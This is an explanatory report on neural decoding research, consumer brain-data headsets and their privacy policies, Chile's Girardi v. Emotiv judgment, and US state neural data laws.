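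The researchers recorded participants' brain activity as they tried to say seven short words, imagined saying them, heard them and read them silently. Each word produced a similar pattern in all four cases, but a weaker one when it was only imagined, heard or read. For one participant, software correctly identified the word she was hearing 92.1% of the time, compared with 80% when she tried to say the words aloud. An implant designed for speaking can therefore also pick up some of what other people say to its user.

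In the main test, three participants imagined saying whole sentences they had been shown, and a computer decoded them in real time. With a 50-word vocabulary, the word error rates were 14%, 24% and 33%. Two participants also used a 125,000-word vocabulary, with error rates from 26% to 54%. The participants preferred imagining speech because it took less effort than trying to speak, which is a good medical reason to develop decoding of imagined speech.

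Kunz and colleagues also looked for inner speech that they had not asked participants to produce. One participant memorised a row of three arrows and then moved a joystick in those directions. The researchers could partly decode the directions from a speech area of her brain while she waited, probably because she was repeating something like "up, right, up" to herself. They could not when she had only one arrow to remember, or when she memorised the shape of a line instead. In another task, two participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, and the decoded numbers tended to rise as they counted.

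Free thought was much harder to decode. When the researchers asked participants to think about, for example, a favourite film quote, the decoder produced more words than when participants tried to clear their minds, but most of the output was gibberish. The researchers did not publish the output because they could not tell whether it matched the participants' thoughts.

Commenting on the counting result, Nita Farahany, an ethicist who writes about brain privacy, said the "boundary between private and public thought may be blurrier than we assume" (ZME Science's *Brain implant translates silent inner speech into words*). Her reading is fair for counting and rehearsing words, which people often do in language, but it may not apply to thoughts that never take the form of words.

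The team tested two ways to keep inner speech private. One, for devices that decode attempted speech, was to train the software to treat inner speech as silence. This worked well on recordings, because brain signals also differ depending on whether a person is trying to speak, but the researchers have not yet tested it in live use.

Researchers added a mental password for devices designed to decode inner speech. The decoder produced no text until the user imagined saying "chitty chitty bang bang". In a test with only one person, it correctly detected whether the user had imagined the password 98.75% of the time, which fits one mistake in 80 attempts.

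The password protects users against accidental output. It gives them much less protection against whoever runs the device, because the locked software has to keep analysing brain signals to recognise the password. The operator could store those signals, or remove the lock in an update.

### Predicting a decision before it is made

In the 1980s, the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet used EEG to show that a slow change in brain activity, the readiness potential, begins several hundred milliseconds before people report deciding to move. Later researchers used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain, to try to predict which choice a person would make. In 2008, Chun Siong Soon and colleagues predicted simple choices with 55–60% accuracy up to seven seconds before people were aware of them, according to *Timing and awareness of movement decisions*.

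In *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI* (2011), Bode, He and colleagues repeated the experiment with a more powerful scanner and analysed the results of 11 students. The students watched a stream of letters, pressed a left or right button whenever they felt like it, and reported which letter had been on the screen when they decided. Software could predict the button from about 7.5 seconds beforehand, but its accuracy never rose above 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. The choices were also arbitrary and had no consequences.

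It is also unclear whether early brain activity means the brain has decided before the person has. Aflalo, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit mechanisms of intention*, recorded single brain cells in two paralysed people with implants. Activity rose sharply hundreds of milliseconds before the participants felt an urge to move, but this was part of a process that began when they chose to take part in that trial. When one participant chose to skip a trial, the activity did not appear or quickly died away. The early signals therefore seem to be part of carrying out a choice the person has already made. Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025), in *Probing for intentions*, likewise concluded that the early part of the readiness potential does not reflect awareness of preparing to move.

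A machine that acts on early brain signals can still cause trouble. A participant in Aflalo and colleagues' research who was playing a virtual piano through an implant said "the keys just automatically hit themselves without me thinking about it". The researchers found that a different decoder design could delay the action until the user intended it.

Recent predictions of free choices are about as accurate as the 2008 ones. *Neural Mechanisms of Willed Attention Control*, published in late 2025, predicted which way people would choose to direct their attention, using EEG from the half-second before a signal told them to choose. The predictions were right 55.7% of the time in one group and 57.3% in another.

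Accuracy is higher when the action is imminent and the software has been trained on the same person's data. *Anticipation Before Action* (2026) tested whether EEG could distinguish people wearing a mixed-reality headset who were looking at an object to select it from those who were merely looking. The best model was right 78.4% of the time on average, using the last three-quarters of a second of EEG, but the researchers ran it only on stored recordings. *Decoding Decision Correctness from EEG Under High Cognitive Workload in Virtual Reality* (2026) used brain activity recorded up to a tenth of a second before a response to predict whether it would be correct.

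In all these experiments, the researchers set the task and knew the possible answers. A border guard who wanted to know whether a traveller was planning a crime would have neither advantage.

### Recording without surgery

EEG and magnetoencephalography (MEG) record from outside the head, where the brain's signals are weak and blurred. MEG, which measures the brain's magnetic fields, gives a cleaner signal than EEG but needs a scanner that fills a room.

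Meta's Brain2Qwerty decodes what people type from their brain activity. Lévy and colleagues tested the original version on 35 healthy volunteers, who briefly memorised sentences and typed them without seeing the result. The system got 32% of characters wrong with MEG and 67% with EEG. Even for the best EEG participant, it got 61% wrong. The wrong letters were often close to the right key on the keyboard, which suggests that the system relied mainly on signals for finger movements and is therefore closer to decoding attempted speech than to decoding thoughts.

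Brain2Qwerty v2 decodes typed sentences from non-invasive brain recordings. To develop it, Zhang, Levy and colleagues recorded nine people for ten hours each as they typed about 22,000 sentences in total (*Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*, 2026). The average word error rate was 39%. According to Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026), the best participant's was 22%, and other non-invasive methods got 8% of words right. Each doubling of the training data brought a similar gain in accuracy, so more recordings would probably improve it further.

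Meta describes v2 as capable of real-time decoding, and Jayalath and Parker Jones note that it does not need to know when the user presses each key. The Next Web reported the opposite on both points, but the limits it described applied to the original version. A more basic problem is that the system learns from people typing, and many of the patients it is meant to help cannot type.

Other non-invasive results looked better than they were. *Decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings across 723 participants* (2024) introduced an influential method that decodes all the words in a sentence together, using recordings made while someone listens or reads. For each word, the software receives three seconds of the recording, starting when the word starts. These segments overlap, and the software can match the shared parts to work out how long each word lasted. "The" is usually much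 shorter than "yesterday", so the lengths help the software guess the words without using any brain activity.

Jayalath and Parker Jones showed this by replacing the brain recordings with artificial signals. With 50 possible words, the method was right 22.3% of the time on real MEG data and 22.0% on the artificial signals. When the software had to decode each real word separately, its accuracy was 9.5%. A similar check on the original Brain2Qwerty suggested that timing explained little of its performance.

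The two researchers then built a decoder without this shortcut, combined five recordings of each word and used a language model to choose plausible sentences. This gave a word error rate of 36.6%, compared with 73.8% for the language model alone. However, the participant was listening to the words, and the software was given each word's start time. The decoder in *Technical Report MEG2text* (2026), from November, also starts from known word timings, and it chooses among 50 candidates.

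The error rates of the main systems look similar, but the tasks were very different:

| Study | Recording | Task | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moses and colleagues | Implant | Trying to speak, 50 words | 25.6% |
| Kunz and colleagues | Implant | Imagining given sentences, 50 words | 14–33% |
| Kunz and colleagues | Implant | Imagining given sentences, 125,000 words | 26–54% |
| Zhang and colleagues | MEG | Typing sentences | 39% |
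| Jayalath and Parker Jones | MEG | Hearing words at known times, 92 words | 36.6% |

### What a consumer EEG headset can infer

A consumer EEG headset cannot transcribe thoughts or inner speech, or reveal what someone plans to do next week. Brain2Qwerty got most characters wrong when decoding typing from laboratory EEG, even though its volunteers cooperated and pressed real keys. In a public test cited by Lévy and colleagues, software using EEG correctly identified which of four movements people were imagining 43.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

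Headsets can estimate broad states. Current devices gather fairly basic information, such as sleep states, according to a July 2025 KFF Health News article in The Colorado Sun. Companies also sell headbands that warn lorry drivers and miners when they are getting drowsy, and others that score attention or stress. These scores are less certain than they look. *Same Brain, Different Prediction* (2026) processed the same EEG recordings in 128 ways, choosing between two common options at each of seven steps, such as filtering, and found that these choices make the results less reliable.

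In a controlled task, a headset can sometimes do more. Researchers at the University of Michigan recorded 12 people with Emotiv's EPOC X, a 14-sensor headset, and predicted whether they intended to cross a road. *Self-Supervised Evolutionary Learning of Neurodynamic Progression and Identity Manifolds from EEG* (2026) reports that the predictions scored 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Predictions at that level would still include many mistakes, and these concerned a choice the person was about to make.

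According to Huxiu, the maker of the BrainBit headband suggests using it to choose partners on dating apps, automatically post the wearer's emotions on social media and reveal consumers' subconscious reactions to products. These suggestions show which new uses companies hope to sell, but they are poor evidence of what the headband can do.

### Attention headbands in schools

The American company BrainCo supplied Chinese primary schools with the Focus EEG headband, which measured how closely pupils were paying attention. According to Huxiu, the data went to the company's servers, where teachers could see them but pupils and parents could not. An earlier Wall Street Journal video report, however, said that parents also received the results. The project stopped soon after the video appeared.

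Teachers have no reliable way to check the headbands' attention scores, since a pupil staring out of the window may be thinking about the lesson. Supporters can argue that the headbands still help teachers notice a child who is struggling, but a child cannot easily refuse to wear one when the rest of the class does. If a school kept the scores, it could later use them to grade pupils or judge their teachers without collecting any new data.

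### What better software could find in old recordings

An EEG recording contains more than the score an app displays, and a company that keeps the recording can analyse it again. The Colorado Sun reported that Cathy Kipp, the state legislator who sponsored Colorado's neural data law, asked "what can you read from it five years from now".

Researchers first used the Michigan recordings in 2024, to predict road crossing. Two years later, *Self-Supervised Evolutionary Learning of Neurodynamic Progression and Identity Manifolds from EEG* used them to look for patterns that distinguish one person from another. Telling 12 people apart is far easier than finding one person among millions, so the result does not show that a headset company could identify a stranger. But if brain signals differ reliably between people, removing names from recordings will not make them anonymous.

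New software also makes it easier to ask different questions of the same data. Researchers previously needed a separate model or output for each kind of question. *EEGJev*, published in November 2026, describes a system that takes a typed question about an EEG recording and picks from a list of possible answers. When the list mixed several kinds of answer, the system picked the right kind 99.7% of the time. This figure does not measure how often the answer itself was correct.

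Stored EEG could also reveal illness. Doctors use EEG to diagnose epilepsy, and the neurologist Sean Pauzauskie noticed that anyone could buy online the devices his epilepsy patients used, but that these buyers didn't get the privacy protections American law gives patients. A simple wellness headband may not record well enough for a diagnosis, but a better device might capture signs of a disease that neither the company nor the customer was looking for.

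Reanalysis also has benefits. Jayalath and Parker Jones exposed the flaw in earlier decoding research by testing the method on publicly available recordings, and Kunz and colleagues have made their recordings public. The people recorded in these studies had agreed to take part in research, but a customer who buys a headband to sleep better has not necessarily agreed to anything similar.

### The review of 30 companies

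The number of companies selling neurotechnology to consumers grew from 41 in 2014 to 153 in 2024, according to CFG, a European think tank. The main evidence on what they may do with customers' data comes from the Neurorights Foundation, an American group that campaigns for legal protection of brain data.

For the foundation's review, *Safeguarding Brain Data*, Genser, Damianos and Yuste (2024) chose 30 companies whose products people could buy online. They compared the companies' privacy policies and user agreements with international privacy standards. They also contacted all 30 companies with questions, and 11 replied.

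| Topic | What the review found among the 30 companies |
|---|---|
| Access | 29 appeared to have access to users' neural data, with no meaningful limits |
| Sharing | 20 said they could share personal data in some circumstances, 1 said it could not, and 9 were unclear |
| Sale | 2 implied that they sold data, 4 said they did not, and 24 did not mention it |
| Deletion | 14 explicitly let customers have their data deleted |
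| Withdrawing consent | 16 explicitly allowed it in some circumstances |
| Encryption | 6 mentioned it |
| Changes to the policy | 10 promised to notify customers meaningfully |

The review examined documents and did not observe what companies did with the data. A company may handle data more carefully than its vague policy requires, or it may break a good policy. This limitation matters most for the boldest figures. Genser and colleagues concluded that 29 companies "can and may" share data, but nine of those had unclear policies. They also wrote that more than 85% of the companies could apparently sell data, but most of those companies had not mentioned sales. Others have since overstated the findings. Huxiu, for instance, reported that two companies had sold brain data, but the review found only that their policies implied it.

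The documents are much better evidence of what the companies had promised customers. Only 13 companies mentioned neural data explicitly, and eight had policies that covered only their websites. Customers of those eight could not learn from the policy how the company would use brain recordings, so they had no stated purpose to hold the company to.

Twelve companies said customers' data could pass to a new owner in a merger or sale, and the other 18 did not address the possibility. Large technology companies have already bought small neurotechnology firms. Snap, for example, bought the headband maker NextMind in 2022. A buyer could analyse old recordings with better software and use them for purposes very different from those customers expected.

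The review describes policies as of early 2024, before Colorado and other states passed neural data laws. Emotiv is one of the few companies whose handling of brain data a court has examined, in a case brought by the Chilean politician Guido Girardi over his own data.

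## Chile: a constitutional right and one court judgment

As a senator, Girardi co-sponsored a 2021 reform that made Chile the first country to give brain activity special protection in its constitution. He later sued Emotiv under the amended constitution, and in August 2023 the Supreme Court ruled in his favour and ordered the company to delete his recordings. Lawyers and campaigners around the world now cite the judgment, but its grounds are narrower than its reputation suggests, and it left most of the follow-up to two Chilean public bodies.

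### The amendment and the law that never followed

Law 21.383, promulgated on 14 October 2021, added a paragraph to the article of Chile's constitution on life and on physical and psychological integrity. The paragraph, reproduced in the Supreme Court's Girardi judgment (Corte Suprema de Chile, 2023), requires scientific and technological development to serve people and respect their life and integrity. It leaves ordinary legislation to set the "requirements, conditions and restrictions" for using technology on people, and requires that legislation to give special protection to brain activity and information that comes from it.

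The constitutional text doesn't use the word "neurorights", though journalists often write that Chile created them. It doesn't list separate rights such as mental privacy, and it doesn't define brain activity. An EEG clearly records brain activity, but the muscle signals that a silent speech interface picks up are a harder case, because they begin in the brain but the sensor measures them in the face.

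Girardi and other senators had introduced a separate neuroprotection bill in October 2020, alongside the amendment, to supply the detailed rules. The original bill applied Chile's organ donation law to neural data, so people could have given their brain data away but not sold them. This would have protected poor people from pressure to sell. Neural data are an awkward fit for organ donation law, though, because a company can copy a recording and analyse it repeatedly for years, whereas a donor gives up a kidney only once. The Senate approved a version of the bill in December 2021, but it stalled in the Chamber of Deputies and does not appear to have become law.

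Congress had not passed the law that the constitution called for, so the judges in Girardi's case had to interpret the amendment without it.

### How Emotiv came to hold the recordings

Emotiv sells the Insight, a wireless EEG headband, for self-tracking and field research, not as a medical device. Girardi's lawyers told the court that it gathers data on gestures, movements, preferences, reaction times and cognitive activity. The evidence on consumer headsets does not support the claim about preferences.

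Girardi bought an Insight headset from Emotiv's website and received it on 21 March 2022, shortly after leaving the Senate. He created an account in the company's cloud and accepted its terms, then accepted them again when he installed the software that links the headset to the account. When he recorded his brain activity, the software stored the recordings in Emotiv's cloud. He had chosen the free licence, so he could not export or import recordings without paying for the "PRO" licence.

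José M. Muñoz, a researcher at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, contributed to an amicus brief (a court submission from someone who is not a party to the case) in support of Girardi. In *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from* (The Transmitter, 2026), Muñoz wrote that the data stayed in the cloud even after a user deleted the account. The privacy policy also let Emotiv share the data with third parties for purposes that Girardi had never specifically approved.

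### The claim and Emotiv's defence

Girardi used a *recurso de protección*, an urgent action under Article 20 of the constitution. It is open to anyone who believes that an illegal or arbitrary act, including one by a private company, has violated or threatened certain constitutional rights. A court of appeal hears the case first, mostly on paper, and can order whatever is needed to restore the right, but it does not award damages. The procedure is quick and does not require a regulator to act. It is less suited to technical disputes, such as whether an anonymised brain recording could be traced back to the person it came from, because there is no full trial with expert witnesses.

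Girardi claimed violations of four rights: integrity, privacy, freedom of conscience and property. He listed the risks he faced:

- someone could identify him from his data
- hackers could steal them
- others could reuse them without permission
- companies could trade them
- the data could serve digital surveillance
- Emotiv could collect them for purposes he had not accepted

Girardi also argued that Emotiv had broken Law 19.628, Chile's 1999 law on personal data, by failing to take due care and by keeping brain data for scientific and historical research after customers closed their accounts.

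Emotiv replied that he had expressly consented, and that he could have withdrawn consent at any time but had never asked to and had not answered its emails on the subject. It called the risks hypothetical and said they applied to any online service that handles personal data. It said it followed the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which is stricter than Chilean law, and stored identifying details separately from other data. Emotiv also said that for research it used only fully anonymised data, which the 1999 law classed as statistics and therefore did not cover.

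The argument that the risks were hypothetical had some merit, since the judgment mentions no hack, sale or misuse of Girardi's recordings. But a *recurso de protección* also covers threats to a right, so he could file one before any leak occurred. The Santiago Court of Appeals dismissed his action on 24 May 2023, and he appealed.

### The Supreme Court's reasoning

On 9 August 2023 the Supreme Court reversed that decision. The judgment's most useful passage on function creep concerns research. Chile's Law 20.120, on scientific research involving human beings, requires a person's prior, express, free and informed consent. The person must know the purpose of the research and sign a record of consent, and researchers must ask for consent again if the terms change significantly.

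The Corte Suprema de Chile rejected Emotiv's argument about anonymised data, holding that the company needed express consent to use recordings for research before it could treat them as statistics it was free to use. The judges also refused to infer that consent from the terms a customer accepts when buying a device. They wrote that information gathered for one purpose must not be used for another unless its owner knows and approves.

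This is a strict form of purpose limitation, and it applies even to anonymised data. It prevents a common form of function creep, in which a company collects recordings to run a product, then removes the names and uses the recordings for its own research. The passage covers only scientific research, so it does not settle whether Emotiv could use recordings for advertising or to improve its software.

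The court gave other reasons for finding that Emotiv had violated Girardi's rights to integrity and privacy. The company had sold the headset without all the relevant authorisations, and the health authorities had not evaluated it in light of the amendment and the other rules the court had set out. The judges reasoned that because brain activity had once been entirely private and handled only in medical settings, the authorities had to examine a device like Insight before allowing its sale.

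This part of the judgment is harder to defend. The Public Health Institute had told the Court of Appeals that Insight needed neither authorisation nor registration, and the Ministry of Health agreed. Only the customs service found a problem, which was that the headset lacked a certificate needed for import. The Supreme Court was therefore asking for a review that health law, as the health authorities understood it, did not require. Critics can fairly object that the amendment leaves such requirements to legislation, so judges should not invent them. The court answered that the amendment is a "direct mandate of protection". If judges could not apply it until Congress passed a law, Congress could block the protection by not passing one.

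The court ruled against Emotiv, but it did not find that the company's security was poor or test whether its anonymisation worked. It also made no finding on freedom of conscience or property, so the judgment does not establish that people own their brain data. Muñoz's summary in The Transmitter, that the court found Emotiv had failed to protect a person's brain data, is a reasonable account of who won but could be misread as describing a finding about security.

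### What the court ordered

Girardi won the case but got only part of what he had asked for:

| Girardi's request | The court's decision |
|---|---|
| Delete his brain data immediately | Granted. Emotiv had to delete everything it had stored from his use of the headset. |
| Change the privacy policy for users in Chile | Not ordered. |
| Stop selling Insight in Chile until the policy changed | Not ordered. The Public Health Institute and the customs authority had to evaluate the case and ensure that the sale and use of the headset, and the handling of its data, complied with the law. |
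| Take any other necessary measures, and pay costs | No further measures and no award of costs. |

The deletion order covered only one customer, so Emotiv could keep the recordings of every other Chilean user unless the authorities intervened. The court gave those authorities no deadline and did not tell them what result to reach. It also asked health and customs officials to look into data handling, which is not their usual work, and Chile had no data protection authority it could ask instead.

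Under Chile's Civil Code, a judgment binds only in the case it decides. Another court may find the reasoning persuasive, but a second Emotiv customer would have to bring a new action and could lose.

### Whether the judgment changed anything

There appears to be no public confirmation that Emotiv deleted Girardi's recordings, and outsiders would find deletion hard to check. The company's defence that its research copies were anonymous makes this harder, because Emotiv could have found and deleted Girardi's copies only if they were not truly anonymous.

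Neither the Public Health Institute nor the customs authority seems to have published an evaluation of Insight, so it is unclear whether the main order led to anything. No Chilean ruling against another neurotechnology company appears to have been reported in the three years since *Girardi v. Emotiv*. That case was brought by a politician with a professional interest in the subject and the support of outside experts. An ordinary customer would have less reason to sue over a headband, particularly without the prospect of damages.

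Another problem is that Emotiv, which is based in San Francisco, might not obey the Chilean courts' orders, even though it defended itself before them. California's statute on recognising foreign judgments covers only judgments for sums of money, and it excludes fines and penalties. To enforce the deletion order there, Girardi would have to rely on comity, the principle that lets American judges give effect to a foreign ruling out of respect for the other country's courts.

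Chile has more power at its own border, where customs officers can stop a headset that lacks the right certificate. This gives a company a reason to comply if it wants to keep selling there, though it may instead stop shipping to a small market. In either case, recordings already on servers abroad stay there.

### Would existing privacy law have been enough?

Some critics of neurorights argue that ordinary privacy law already protects brain data, and the judgment supports their argument. The research consent rule came from a statute that predates the amendment by 15 years, the constitution already protected privacy, and the 1999 law already let people demand the deletion of their data. Tech Policy Press' *Neurodata* found that many requirements in the world's data protection laws would apply to personal data from consumer neurotechnology, though it left open whether they protect people enough.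 If the older rules produced the result, the amendment may have added little apart from publicity.

The usual reply is that data protection law applies only to personal data, meaning data about an identifiable person. *Chilean Supreme Court ruling on the protection of brain activity* (2024), an analysis of the case in *Frontiers in Psychology*, centres on whether brain recordings count as personal data. If Emotiv described its anonymisation accurately, the 1999 law would not have covered its research use of the recordings.

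This reply shows that the 1999 law had a gap, but not that filling it required a constitutional amendment. The court used the research law to overcome the anonymisation defence. The amendment mattered more to the requirement that the authorities examine the headset, the part of the ruling with the weakest basis in statute.

Some supporters of new rights think privacy is too narrow an aim. *Brain privacy rights are not enough*, a Tech Policy Press article by someone who wrote an amicus brief in the Chilean case, calls for stronger protection of freedom of thought because companies can refine raw brain data into sensitive information about a person's mental life. The worry is plausible, but *Girardi* does not directly support such a right, because the court did not address freedom of conscience.

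Both sides can agree that the 1999 law had a more practical weakness. It had no specialised regulator, people with complaints had to go to court, and fines for most breaches were less than about $1,000.

### The new data protection law, postponed to October 2027

Law 21.719, published in December 2024, is meant to fix this. It creates a Personal Data Protection Agency that can investigate and impose fines. The law was due to take effect on 1 December 2026, but in November Congress voted to postpone it to 15 October 2027, partly because the agency did not yet exist, according to 24 Horas' *La ley se posterga, pero los riesgos siguen* (2026). El Mostrador's *Cámara aprueba postergar Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2026) described the bill as ready to become law after the Chamber of Deputies approved it. The government still had to publish the bill before 1 December for the postponement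 to take effect. Assuming it did, the 1999 law remains in force.

The agency should have been operating by 1 June 2026, six months before the law took effect. In the middle of the year it had still not been set up, and a professional association of data protection specialists publicly urged the government and the Senate to resolve the problem, according to Hivos, a Dutch development organisation. *La difícil implementación de la ley de protección de datos personales* (Marusic, 2026) reported in August that associations of large companies wanted the law postponed because companies could not be certain what it required without an agency to interpret it.

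On 1 September, the government sent the Senate a bill to delay the law by a year. *Protección de datos personales* (Senado de Chile, 2026) reported that the bill would leave the law's duties unchanged and enlarge the agency's council from three members to five. The president appoints the members with the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, which usually requires a deal between parties. At a committee hearing in October, the former senator Felipe Harboe suggested phasing the law in and keeping its substantive rules in force. Congress settled on a single new date, about six weeks earlier than the government had proposed, and arranged for the council members to be appointed early. El Mostrador reported that the government expects the agency to set its criteria for applying the law before October 2027.

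The companies had a reasonable point, since it is hard to comply with a law when its regulator has issued no guidance. But the delay removes the pressure the original deadline put on the government, and customers will wait longer for a public body that can act on their complaints.

Once the law applies, the agency will be able to fine companies in *unidades tributarias mensuales* (UTM), a unit that Chile adjusts for inflation:

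| Type of breach | Maximum fine | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 5,000 UTM | $375,000 |
| Serious | 10,000 UTM | $750,000 |
| Very serious | 20,000 UTM | $1.5 million |

Repeat offenders risk up to three times as much, and for larger companies the maximum can rise to 2% or 4% of annual revenue, depending on the breach. These amounts could matter to a headset maker. Large technology companies would hardly notice the basic fines, but fines based on revenue could hurt them.

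The first fines may take longer still. The government's bill, as submitted, would let the agency issue written reprimands to any organisation in the law's first year, according to *Government Submits Bill Postponing by One Year the Entry into Force* (2026) by the Chilean law firm Carey. If Congress kept that provision, the agency could issue reprimands instead of fines until October 2028.

The law gives extra protection to sensitive data, including health and biometric data, but does not name brain data. A recording that reveals epilepsy would probably qualify as health data. It is less certain that an attention score from a headband would, and the agency or the courts will have to decide. Individuals will be able to claim compensation only after the agency or a court has found a breach, which is a weaker right than a full private right of action.

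Law 21.719 also covers foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in Chile or monitor their behaviour there. A company like Emotiv will have to provide a working contact address for its users and the agency. This makes it easier to send the company a demand, but it doesn't make a fine easier to collect in California, because the state's statute on foreign judgments excludes penalties.

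### Measures in other countries and international bodies

In December 2023 the Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul amended its constitution to protect mental integrity. The amendment binds the state's own authorities but doesn't change national data protection law. Two proposals in the federal Congress appear not to have passed. A constitutional amendment proposed in 2023 would protect mental integrity and algorithmic transparency, and a 2022 bill would classify neural data as sensitive under the national data protection law. The bill would probably do more for customers in the short term, because Brazil already has a data protection authority that could enforce it.

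Mexican legislators have introduced constitutional proposals and a bill for a general law on neurorights, but none of these appears to have passed.

European politicians have mostly tried to adapt existing laws instead of creating new rights, according to futuros.gob.es, a Spanish government site. One exception is the Spanish region of Cantabria, which in 2025 introduced what the site calls the first European legislative proposal to protect neurodata explicitly. Spain's 2021 Digital Rights Charter addresses cognitive liberty, the freedom to control one's own mind, but it creates no enforceable rights.

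UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, adopted in November 2025, covers a broader range of data than Chile's amendment. The *Mind Your Mind Guide* (2026), from the European neuroscience research organisation EBRAINS, notes that UNESCO uses the term "indirect neural data" for information from technologies such as eye tracking, heart rate monitors and facial expression analysis. A government that followed this approach could regulate a device that infers someone's mood from their cheek muscles without first proving that the device measures the brain.

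UNESCO's member states do not have to follow the recommendation, but the organisation's constitution requires them to submit it to their competent national authorities within a year and to report on what they have done. The United States, where Emotiv is based, announced in 2025 that it would leave UNESCO at the end of 2026.

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that coordinates economic policy, published a paper on governing neurodata in October 2026. Its recommendations, which do not bind governments or companies, include clarifying how the law classifies neurodata and who is responsible for them, setting common technical standards, sharing data securely and cooperating across borders. LaCasse reports in *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues* that Christina Michelakaki, an OECD analyst, argued that a single set of rules would not suit companies that collect and use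 brain data in such different ways.

The paper draws on a study of 16 neurotechnology companies in six countries. The companies distinguished bodily measurements from "inferred data", such as an AI model's estimate of a person's emotions. Jared Genser, a lawyer for the Neurorights Foundation and co-author of its review of 30 companies, wants the law to treat neural data and any inferences from them as sensitive from the start. This would cover a mood score even after a company had deleted the recording it was based on.

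Genser also pointed out that the 16 companies reported dealing with medical device regulators, but almost none reported contact with data protection authorities. The sample is too small to describe the whole industry, and companies that make medical devices have to deal with health regulators. Still, health regulators mainly check whether a device is safe and works, and the one in Girardi's case had found that the headset needed no approval. Britain's data protection regulator told LaCasse that it aims to open a public consultation on neurodata guidance in early 2027.

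## Colorado and the other American states that define neural data

Chile protected brain activity in its constitution but never passed the detailed law to go with it. American states have mostly added "neural data" to privacy statutes that already imposed duties on companies and named an official to enforce them. Colorado did so first, in April 2024, and California, Montana, Connecticut, Vermont and Delaware have followed. Their definitions differ enough that a device can be covered by one state's law but not another's.

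### Colorado: must the data identify someone?

The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1058* (2024) defines neural data as information "generated by the measurement of the activity" of a person's "central or peripheral nervous systems" that "can be processed by or with the assistance of a device". Colorado's House passed the bill by 61 votes to 1 and its Senate by 34 to 0, according to the General Assembly's *Protect Privacy of Biological Data* (2024). It took effect on 7 August 2024.

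Companies in Colorado need consent to process "sensitive data". The bill extended this rule to neural data indirectly, by adding the wider category of "biological data" to the list of sensitive data. Biological data are bodily measurements "used or intended to be used", alone or with other data, "for identification purposes", and a further sentence includes neural data in the category.

Lawyers disagree about whether the identification condition also applies to neural data. Victory (2025), in *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem*, thought that it does, and that the law may therefore cover few consumer products, if any. For example, a meditation headband's app measures brain activity to estimate how calm the wearer is, but it doesn't need the brain signals to identify the wearer, who has already logged in. The same is true of headbands that score attention, drowsiness or stress, so on Victory's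 reading the law leaves out most products that infer a state of mind.

The law firm Hunton took the opposite view in *Colorado Amends Privacy Act with H.B. 1058* (2024), noting that the definition of neural data does not itself mention identification. It also cited the legislature's finding that neural data always contain information that "may link the data to an identified or identifiable individual". The bill's opening declaration also gives this view some support, since it lists biological data and neural data as two separate additions to the sensitive category.

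The operative text supports Victory's reading. The amended list names only biological data, and a company can hold data that *may* identify someone without using them for that purpose. But that reading would exclude nearly all the consumer devices that legislators cited as their reason for acting, so a court might be reluctant to adopt it. Naming neural data separately in the restrictions would avoid the problem. Alabama's HB 263, introduced in 2026, does this while borrowing both of Colorado's definitions, according to a survey of that year's bills by the law firm Cooley (2026).

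Where Colorado's law does apply, its rules are fairly strong. Spivack and Victory (2025), in *State Neural Data Laws, Summer 2025*, noted that a company must ask for consent again if a customer has not interacted with it for 24 months. If the customer withdraws consent, the company must delete the data, anonymise them permanently or make them inaccessible. The renewal rule helps prevent function creep, because a company could not keep analysing the recordings of someone who stopped using its headband three years ago without new consent.

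### California: protection when a company draws inferences

California's governor signed SB 1223 on 28 September 2024, according to Baker McKenzie's *Minding Your Data* (2024), and the law has applied since 1 January 2025. It covers information from measuring the central or peripheral nervous system, if that information is "not inferred from nonneural information". A company's guess about a customer's attention based on eye movements is therefore not neural data under the California law, even if it is as revealing as a guess based on an EEG.

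California gives sensitive information extra protection only when a company collects or uses it to infer characteristics about a person. This condition suits consumer headsets much better than Colorado's identification condition, because the headsets are usually meant to infer things about the wearer.

The protection itself is weaker, because a company may process neural data without asking first. Customers can limit the company to certain business purposes and to uses necessary for the service an average customer would expect, but only if they ask. A headband maker that wanted to reuse attention scores for market research would have to notify customers and let them object. Most people never change a default setting, so the company could probably reuse many customers' scores.

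### Montana: strict consent rules that may bind almost nobody

Montana Legislature's *SB 163* (2025), in force since 1 October 2025, amended a genetic privacy law instead of a general consumer statute. It requires express consent for collecting "neurotechnology data", and separate consent for passing the data to a named third party and for using them beyond a product's primary purpose. Companies also need consent for research, marketing and sale, and for giving the data to insurers or the customer's employer. On paper, no other state does more to stop companies from using data for a new purpose.

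The duties apply only to an "entity", however, and the amended law still defines an entity as an organisation that sells genetic tests to consumers or handles genetic data. Victory thought this old definition might severely narrow the law, perhaps by accident, whereas Mathews (2025), in *Comparing New Neural Data Privacy Laws In 4States*, described the law as applying broadly to anyone who handles Montana residents' neural data. The text supports Victory's reading, because even the new consent rule refers to data that a company collects through its "genetic testing product or service", which does not describe a headband. An EEG company with no genetics business could argue that none of the duties apply to it.

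Montana also excludes "nonneural information", meaning the "downstream physical effects of neural activity", such as pupil dilation, motor activity and breathing rate. Legislators need some limit of this kind because, as Victory pointed out, typing on a keyboard also involves nerve signals, and a law that treated every keystroke as neural data would be unworkable. But the exclusion also covers signals that companies could use to infer emotion.

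### Connecticut and Vermont: the brain and spinal cord only

Connecticut's SB 1295, in force since July 2026, covers only information from measuring the central nervous system. A different bill from 2025, *Substitute Bill No. 1356* (LegiPlex), had a wider definition that included the peripheral nervous system. Mathews suggested that legislators probably considered peripheral data less sensitive. The narrower definition avoids the keyboard problem, but Victory doubted that anyone can cleanly separate data from two systems that constantly exchange signals.

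Vermont passed two laws within a month. Governor Phil Scott signed Act 101 on 18 May 2026. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) recognises six rights:

- mental and neural data privacy
- freedom of thought
- freedom from discrimination in the development and use of neurotechnology
- the right to change a decision about neurotechnology
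- protection from unauthorised access to or manipulation of brain activity
- protection from unauthorised alteration of mental functions critical to personality

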